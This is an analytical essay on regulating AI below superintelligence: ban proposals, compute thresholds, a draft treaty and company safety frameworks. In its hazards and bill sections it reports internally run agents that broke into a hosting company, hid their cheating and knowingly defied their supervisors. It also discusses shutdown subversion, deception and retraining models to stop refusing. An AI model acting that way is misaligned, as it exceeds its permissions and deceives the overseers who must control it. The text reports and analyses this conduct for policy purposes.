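# Rules for AI risks below superintelligence, and how they would work beside a ban

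## Which AI risks a ban on superintelligence leaves open

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several of the largest AI companies intend to. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked governments to ban it. AI systems that fall short of superintelligence can also do serious damage. They can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, and some have acted outside their instructions. A separate set of rules deals with those systems: safety policies that companies write for themselves, a European Union regulation, a few American state laws, and controls on computer chips. How these rules would fit with a ban depends first on what the ban would cover.

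### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, launched the best-known call for a prohibition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

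The Statement's signatories include Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, both named in the headline of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The organisers publish two different totals. The Statement's own site lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015.

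The institute also released a national US poll. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Strong regulation was more popular than the prohibition in this poll, though a campaign's own poll deserves some caution.

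The sentence contains no test for recognising a superintelligence and does not specify which activities count as developing one. It also leaves open whose agreement makes a scientific consensus, how to measure public buy-in, and who would enforce the prohibition. The definition of superintelligence varies too. A context note above the Statement uses "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement uses "most cognitive tasks", which is a much lower threshold.

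Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected mainly to the vagueness. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts his exchange with Max Tegmark, the institute's president. Ball argued that any workable version of the policy would look far less attractive than the sentence people signed, and that he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Tegmark answered that people rightly called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition but a weaker defence of a statute, because inspectors cannot enforce a child labour law until it sets an age. Russell denied that the Statement was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

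This kind of vagueness is common in the field. *Red lines* are limits that a government treats as absolute, like those in the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the red lines proposed for AI as largely qualitative. Despite this vagueness, the campaign for a ban has continued. Miotti (2026) renewed the demand in September in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, and others have drafted bills and treaties to put a ban into law.

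### Models, weights and computing power

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Most modern models are neural networks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes these as mathematical structures made up of billions or trillions of numbers called *weights*. During training, a computer measures how badly the network performs a task, adjusts the weights so that it performs slightly better, and repeats this many times. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

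*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each weight and each token of text, a token being a word or part of a word. Two of the six go on running the text through the network and four on working out the corrections. So a model with 500 billion weights that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about

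6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Lawmakers like to use the number of training operations because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for ability, since a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

A *general-purpose model* can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* takes this definition from an expert review backed by more than 30 nations. An *AI agent* is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or command line, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *Internal use* is a developer's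 use of a model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it.

### Why the line leaves weaker systems alone

A superintelligence, by definition, must beat every human by a significant margin at essentially every cognitive task. A model could design viruses better than any virologist and find software flaws faster than any hacker, but be mediocre at running a business or planning a year ahead. It would not be a superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would permit it, even if everyone agreed that its two narrow skills made it dangerous.

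Supporters of the Statement know that it leaves other AI risks unaddressed, and they mostly intended this narrow scope. thezvi, who signed it, did not read it as a request to pause AI or stop building "ordinary AIs", and expected a reasonable version to have little effect on development as long as superintelligence remained some years off. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, argues that the unacceptable danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks powerful tools without that combination would still be "highly disruptive" and require careful management, but that societies can govern their risks like those of other powerful technologies. His argument is reasonable but incomplete, because someone has to govern these tools and a ban on superintelligence would not determine who.

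There is also a case that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit, or at least the wrong thing to limit on its own. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, splits an AI agent's effect on the world into three terms:

IKC + KC + C

Here *I* is intelligence, meaning skill at choosing which ideas are worth testing, *K* is usable knowledge, and *C* is control, meaning the actions that the agent's permissions, tools and physical access allow. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with no control scores zero however intelligent it is, while an agent with full knowledge and full control but no intelligence scores 2 out of 3. Luuk assumed the equal weighting of the terms, so the two-thirds score is an illustration, not a measurement. It shows how someone with good instructions and enough access would not need exceptional intelligence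 to do harm.

Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents of different intelligence searched for improvements by testing hypotheses, with each test taking the same time for every agent. In a digital setting, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The simulation is a toy model in which agents can't bypass authorisation, though a real agent might. Luuk concedes that the protection is weakest where everything happens inside computers. But limits on access work on agents at any level of ability, and a ban on superintelligence doesn't include such limits.

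In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments that left out existing AI systems and covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) objected that this largely excused companies from responsibility for the products they were then releasing. His doubts about the pace of AI progress have since proved wrong, but his objection to how the commitments were drafted still holds.

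### Six hazards below the line

The International AI Safety Report 2026, the source of that definition of general-purpose AI, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes help with weapons and cyberattacks. Agents that take actions nobody authorised belong under malfunctions, and job loss and concentrated power under systemic risks. Two further hazards concern models still unreleased inside a company and models whose weights someone has stolen or published.

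These hazards already exist. By late 2026, companies had deployed agents that browse the web and write and run code unaided. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, had also reported the solution of a longstanding open problem in mathematics and a US government request to hold back a new model for testing.

A ban on superintelligence would leave open the risk that less capable models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). It is less clear how much models help such people. A 2025 laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site found that AI models did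 not make novices better at the work, and one explanation was that biology depends on hands-on skill that text cannot convey. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a second explanation in the participants' transcripts, which they describe in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*: the models had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the 2025 result is now less reassuring, though novices still need practical skill. In October the UK's AI Security Institute found that models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

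Cyberattacks are a clearer case. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in their attacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, and AI systems can find software flaws for them to exploit. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models below superintelligence, because of their cyber capabilities.

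AI can cause harm without a malicious user. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally communicated and cooperated with one another, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The more an agent does on its own, the harder it is for a person to step in before a failure causes damage, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which cites the same expert review.

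Those agents were not a product, and no customer was using them. A developer can run its strongest model internally for months without outsiders knowing, and can use it to write code and design experiments for its successor. Researchers call this loop, in which each model helps build the next, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Aguirre expects runaway growth in capability once AI systems match human researchers at AI research. In September 2026, three civil-society groups used the UN General Assembly to urge governments to limit the practice, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Internal use also matters to the ban's supporters, because if this loop produces superintelligence, weaker, legal models will have built it, and a regulator who watches only for the finished system may notice too late.

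Most of a developer's safeguards stop working once other people have copies of a model's weights, and neither the developer nor a court can recall those copies. Anthropic could block the scientists because they reached Claude through Anthropic's service. If they had instead downloaded an open-weight model, retrained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and run it on their own machines, its developer would have had no account to close and probably wouldn't have known. According to IISD's summary, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. Theft has the same effect, except that the thief may get a model that its developer considered too dangerous to publish.

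Job loss and concentrated power build up gradually, without a single identifiable disaster. If ten thousand firms each leave a few posts unfilled because an AI system now does the work, no single decision counts as an incident, but income still shifts towards whoever owns the systems. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a warning about AI and jobs, reposted in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). But of 16 leading economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey a month earlier, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Aguirre worries that a handful of giant companies could absorb large parts of social and economic life. He has superhuman AI in mind, but this would not require a system that beats every human at everything.

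### Four things a rule can do

A rule can make developers *disclose* publicly what dangers they look for and what they plan to do about them. It can make them *test* a model before the public can use it, for example by having someone measure its grasp of virology. It can make them *report* to an authority when something has gone wrong. And it can *stop* them by forbidding a training run, blocking a release or ordering a model's withdrawal.

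A measure can perform one of these functions without performing the others. A company can publish a good policy without testing anything. In the summer of 2026, the White House provided for testing without disclosure when it announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but declined to make it public. OpenAI, responding to a request, showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" while the government assessed it, which combined a test with a short stop. Reporting does little against slow harms because there is no event to report, and an order to withdraw a model achieves very little once its weights are public.

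The Statement on Superintelligence contains only a stop, for one kind of system. Even that stop needs the other functions, since without test results and reports an authority cannot tell how close a developer is to building such a system. Aguirre's own programme reflects this need by beginning with standard measurement and reporting of the computing power used to train and run AI. Hard caps on that computing power come second, followed by strict liability for the most dangerous systems and safety requirements that rise with the risk, including proportionate oversight for the weaker systems that a ban would allow.

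## Ban proposals that also regulate weaker systems

Four proposals go further than the Statement on Superintelligence by combining a ban with rules for less capable AI. They are the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress; a draft treaty; Anthony Aguirre's programme, which ends in graded oversight; and a declaration of principles. All four would stop superintelligence, but they differ widely in where the ban begins, and so in how much AI they leave to ordinary regulation.

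### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause work on the most advanced systems below that level until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules for them. Sanders had proposed a blunter bill in the U.S. Senate in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards.

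*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar published before the full text, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they do. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

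The words "match or exceed" set a much lower bar than the usual definition, under which a superintelligence must significantly outperform every human at essentially everything. A model might write software, translate contracts, keep accounts and answer medical questions only about as well as a competent professional. Most researchers would call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, but under the summary's wording it would be a superintelligence, and building it would be a crime. Another bill, whose text appears on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, defines AGI in nearly the same words, "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A Senate bill from 2025 adds further conditions. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, officials would have to assess systems that match people in most domains, can operate alone for long periods, and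 might modify themselves to escape human control.

The sponsors may have dropped "match" before they introduced the bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Two other reports from 23 September, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), use "exceeds".

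Dropping the word would help less than it seems to, because a definition that refers only to "human" performance doesn't specify which humans. People vary enormously in ability, so a system can exceed the average adult at a task and still do worse than any specialist. A prosecutor could compare the system with an average adult, while the company could compare it with a Nobel laureate. By late 2026 the best models arguably already beat the average adult at most tasks that can be done at a keyboard. The usual definition avoids this dispute by specifying "all humans".

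The disempowerment definition has a different problem, which is that nobody can safely test whether a system is able to overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer the answer from smaller tests, such as whether the system can break into a mock power grid or persuade people to act against their interests, and then argue about how much the results prove. The definition is still useful because it covers systems that are dangerous without being good at everything, such as one that combines exceptional hacking with long-range planning.

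#### Precursor characteristics

The bill reaches furthest below superintelligence in how it treats what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. So a model that was brilliant at virology but mediocre at business would no longer escape regulation simply because it was not a superintelligence.

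It is less clear what would happen to a system with one of these characteristics. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, likewise extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". But in the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, and Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that regulators should watch for. A company that finds that its model helps with nerve agents could retrain the model and carry on if the law requires only removal, but under a ban it may already have broken the law by the time it gets its own test results.

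Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The objection has some merit. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Even a chatbot that can only write a convincing letter from a fictitious bank has the capacity to deceive humans, and a law that set no minimum level for that capacity would cover it.

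The sponsors could answer much of this objection by specifying levels. For weapons, a regulator could limit how much further novices get with the model than with an ordinary web search. Tests of this difference exist, but their results can be as hard to interpret as those of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. If a prison sentence depended on such a result, virologists for each side would dispute it in court.

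#### The pause, the department and the penalties

The pause covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan's account of the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The EU AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model at that level poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. The model in the earlier example, at 6 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the pause. Most smaller models would not, and Casar stressed that the bill would leave many AI systems alone.

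The pause would start immediately and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Neither condition has a deadline, so the pause's length would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the Senate confirmed its leaders, and on which president chose them. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and an administration with that outlook could end the pause by issuing weak rules.

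After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department, in effect a licence, to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lifecycle, including during internal use. Of the four things a rule can do, these requirements thoroughly cover testing and stopping. The sponsors' summary includes no duty to report incidents, even though their announcement criticises OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the July break-in. The department could presumably add one when it wrote its rules.

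An individual who violated or tried to circumvent the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a popular term for forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But prosecutors can identify a nuclear weapon more easily than a superintelligence, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand well enough to obey. Harsher sentences require a more precise definition of superintelligence, and the current definition is not precise enough for sentences this severe.

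The sponsors present the pause as a way to hold companies to their own commitments. Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology became too advanced for them to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some of the companies' own staff support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who argued that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". In September 2026, Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

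### A treaty based on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty limits the number of operations anyone may use to train a model, and its operative rules almost entirely avoid defining superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limits, and an international technical body would run the inspections.

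The treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must get approval before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and accept monitoring during it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted.

The earlier rule of thumb, six operations for each weight and each token, gives an idea of what these numbers mean. A model with 50 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

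That is three times the limit, so the treaty would forbid training the model, although many companies could afford to do it. A model with 10 billion weights trained on 5 trillion tokens needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its developer could go ahead with approval and monitoring. A model with one billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and a university department could train it without asking anyone.

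The same runs look very different under the other rules:

| Training run | Draft treaty | Sanders–Casar pause | EU systemic-risk duties | US state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Free | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Forbidden | Paused | Presumed to apply | Outside |
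| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Forbidden | Paused | Presumed to apply | Apply |

The treaty's limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP at which California's duties for frontier models begin. If governments adopted the treaty now, no developer could lawfully train a new model that reached either threshold, so the European and Californian laws would mostly govern existing models. Those laws would still be useful, because the treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, and criminals could still misuse existing models and agents could still misbehave. But a legislature that wanted tests or incident reports for new models would have to lower its threshold. The EU has slightly more flexibility, because its officials can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class.

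Developers can also improve an existing model with further training, known as *post-training*, which costs far less than training a new one. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. Otherwise, a company could keep making its strongest 2026 model more capable without ever starting a run of 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety testing and for fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

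#### Chips and research

Enforcing a treaty like this depends on detecting forbidden training runs. Scher and colleagues would therefore require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would have great difficulty breaking the main prohibition. Inspectors would also have to look for smugglers, who could train faster by connecting many small clusters.

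The draft treaty also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and it lets the technical body revise the thresholds, because more efficient training methods would weaken the limit. If a new method produced the same ability with a tenth of the operations, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 10^25. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the proposal. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but a better algorithm may exist only in a notebook or in a few people's heads, and much of the same mathematics is useful for making ordinary AI cheaper.

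### Aguirre's caps and graded duties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit and ten times the Californian threshold. He would also cap the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed cap would restrict a company that could otherwise stay within the training limit and run its model as an enormous number of fast copies working together, which might accomplish things that a single copy could not.

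Below the caps, a developer's duties would depend on three properties. *Autonomy* is a system's ability to pursue goals with little supervision, *generality* is the breadth of tasks it can handle, and *intelligence* is how well it performs them. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in this sense, but it is narrow and does not act on its own. A chatbot that only answers questions is both general and intelligent. An agent that plans a project, writes the code and fixes its own mistakes for several days begins to combine all three.

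Aguirre would place no special duties on developers of systems that are weak in all three properties. If a system is strong in one, the requirements would depend on its use. If it is strong in two, the developer would have to register the model before training it, then pass independent audits and present a *safety case* before releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk of major harm is below a set level. If a system is strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began, and the developer would face strict liability, meaning that victims could claim compensation without proving negligence.

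These grades fit the hazards better than a single line does. The protein program can be dangerous mainly if someone wants to misuse it, so it makes sense to regulate its use. An agent that combines all three properties can cause harm that nobody intended, so it makes sense to examine it before it is built. But none of the three properties has an agreed scale. An agent that works unaided for an hour was impressive in 2025 and is ordinary now, so someone would have to decide what counts as "strong" and revise that decision every year or so. An arbitrary scale would still do less damage here than in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the makers of a model just over one of Aguirre's boundaries would face an extra audit, while those who crossed the bill's boundary could go to prison.

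Under Aguirre's caps, the EU's systemic-risk duties and the state laws would still cover new models up to 10^27 FLOP, a range that included the largest models known when he wrote in early 2025. His programme needs that regulation because it permits powerful new systems that the draft treaty would prevent.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a politically mixed coalition released in March 2026, covers more subjects in less detail. It repeats the Statement's call for a prohibition and asks for off-switches on powerful systems. It also asks for a ban on designs that can replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. These abilities resemble the Sanders–Casar precursor characteristics. Other demands concern concentrated power, legal responsibility for AI companies, and tests of chatbots before companies release them to children.

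The declaration therefore covers hazards that the draft treaty barely addresses. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself may have been trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP, and freezing the size of new models would not change it. But the declaration contains no thresholds and creates no authority, so someone would still have to write the legislation. For example, its supporters could agree to require an off-switch without deciding who tests it, or what happens when a model without one is running on a private individual's computer.

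### Drawing a line that inspectors can use

The proposals use two kinds of line. A line based on capability corresponds directly to what people fear, but a developer can measure an ability only in a system that already has it. Someone who trains a model in good faith may discover at the end that it exceeds human performance in most domains, and under the Sanders–Casar bill, developing it would already have been illegal. The bill's pre-development plans would reduce this problem, since the department could forecast a model's abilities and refuse permission, but such forecasts are often wrong.

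An inspector can check a threshold based on training compute without judging whether a model's essay is better than a human's. But training compute is only loosely related to danger. A narrow biological model might become dangerous with relatively little compute, while a much larger model trained on old novels might be harmless.

Sanders and Casar use capability for the permanent ban and compute for the pause, which produces some awkward cases. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for the pause to apply. If the company then finds that the model gives substantial help with chemical weapons, the ban may apply, because such help is a precursor characteristic. A developer of a larger but harmless model would have to stop and wait for the department, even though nobody had accused it of building anything dangerous. Both results are defensible, but a company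 would need to apply both tests to know its position.

The best arrangement is probably for authorities to use compute to decide which models to examine, and capability to decide what to do about them. Officials would accept examining some harmless models, because their developers would face an examination and not a criminal charge. Aguirre's plan is close to this for models below his caps. The arrangement would still need a separate way to cover small specialised models, which could fall below almost any general compute threshold.

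### Should a ban and regulation come together?

One argument for pairing a ban with rules for weaker systems is that both need the same people and equipment. Inspectors who enforce a limit on training compute have to know where the chips are, who is using them and for roughly how long. With those records, they could also catch a company that trained a smaller model and skipped a compulsory test. A virology test can show whether a model has a forbidden precursor ability, and the developer can use the same score to decide whether to protect the weights or make the model refuse certain questions. Governments have few people who can run such tests, so having one office run them for the ban and another for everything else would be wasteful.

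Regulating weaker systems alongside a ban also reduces the incentive to build right up to the ban's threshold. Under a ban alone, a company just below the threshold would have no extra duties and nearly all the commercial advantage, so every competitor would want to be there. A small error in measuring a model could then lead a company to cross the threshold. If duties increase as systems become more capable, development just below the threshold becomes slow and expensive. Companies would have a reason to stop earlier, and regulators would have been watching them for some time before they got close.

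However, a bill that combines a ban with rules for weaker systems contains more definitions that people can dispute. Dean Ball warned that a workable ban would look less attractive than the Statement, and the Sanders–Casar bill supports his warning to some extent. It has to define superintelligence, advanced AI and precursor characteristics, and critics have focused on the weakest of the three definitions. Compulsory weapons tests for large models would be easier to define than any of these terms, but they might now have to wait while Congress argues about what counts as human cognitive performance.

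A package can also lose supporters. Some legislators would vote for testing but not for a pause, and they will vote against a bill that contains both. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Three weeks earlier he had asked for an enforceable and verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he was already concerned about the danger. Regulation had more support than a ban in the Future of Life Institute's poll, which suggests that combining them would hurt regulation's chances more than the ban's.

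Some of the ban's supporters worry that regulation will look like permission. If a federal department charters a company and approves its model, customers may assume that the government has found it safe, and the company may argue the same in court after an accident. A regulator that depends on the industry for expertise may also become reluctant to refuse approval. These are real risks, but a ban that doesn't mention weaker systems also permits them, without any conditions. A legislature can reduce the risks of regulation by stating that approval does not protect a company from lawsuits. Aguirre's proposal goes further by making the developers of the most dangerous permitted systems strictly liable.

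Scher and colleagues have a more radical reply to the demand for regulating weaker systems. They argue that one strict and verifiable limit, a halt on training larger models, would prevent much of the misuse and instability that many separate regulations would try to manage. It would also reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. If nobody trains larger models, terrorists do not get better AI assistants, and states have less reason to fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage. That fear could start a war, since a government that expects to fall permanently behind next year may attack the other side's data centres this year.

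The argument works well for dangers that have not yet arrived but is much weaker for existing ones. A treaty signed today would not recall published model weights or stop criminals from using existing models to find software flaws. People also keep finding better ways to use existing models without new training runs, by connecting them to new tools or running them in larger groups. Setting a treaty's limit lower reduces the number of new hazards regulators face, but they still have to deal with all the existing ones.

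The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, rejects the ban itself. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). He was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors had published the full text, and Casar has since said the bill would allow those medical breakthroughs. The objection is stronger against the pause and the draft treaty than against a narrow ban on superintelligence. A pharmaceutical company does not obviously need a system that beats all humans at everything, but might well benefit from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Supporters of a treaty with a limit of 10^24 have to concede that some of those benefits would come later or not at all, and argue that the delay is worth it.

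According to Casar, some people in the technology industry also oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The draft treaty meets this objection by starting with the United States and China together. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American developers first and direct the government to seek agreements and use export controls abroad. If negotiations failed, American companies would have stopped while their foreign competitors continued. Ordinary safety duties would put companies at a much smaller disadvantage, since a company that has to test its models for weapons skills can still sell them. A single country can therefore adopt such duties without waiting for others.

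## Safety frameworks written by the developers

AI companies wrote rules for their own models before any legislature did. A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Google DeepMind was the third of the leading developers to adopt one, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later based laws on these documents, as GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Some of those laws now require large developers to have a framework, but the companies still choose most of what goes into it.

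### From a hazard to a release decision

A developer first chooses a hazard, such as biological and chemical weapons, and then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of a dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

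The next step is to test the model. Testers might give it virology questions or ask it to plan laboratory work. They also have to look for abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary use, because a determined attacker may spend weeks finding the right prompts. Without this search, which researchers call *elicitation*, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. METR found provisions on elicitation in only seven of the twelve policies.

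Anthropic's early policy reserved 1% of computing power for elicitation and called for a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold. The company replaced both with more general requirements in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise buffer. Staff now have to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, using whatever evidence they consider relevant. This is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check than a sixfold buffer.

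If a model may have crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. Only trusted users are exempt. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find *jailbreaks* (ways to get past these protections) and protects the model's weights against theft.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, limit who can use it, or hold it back. That person usually runs the company that wants to sell the model. Nobody can be sure at this stage that the tests found everything.

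### The frameworks in force in late 2026

The three leading developers update their frameworks at different rates. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, its fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties and said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach.

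| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Described separately for each hazard | "High" and "Critical" | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
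| Who decides | Chief executive and a designated officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside review | Compulsory only in narrow circumstances | At the company's discretion | Limited |
| Promise to stop | Depends on competitors | Halt at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Conditions for halting |

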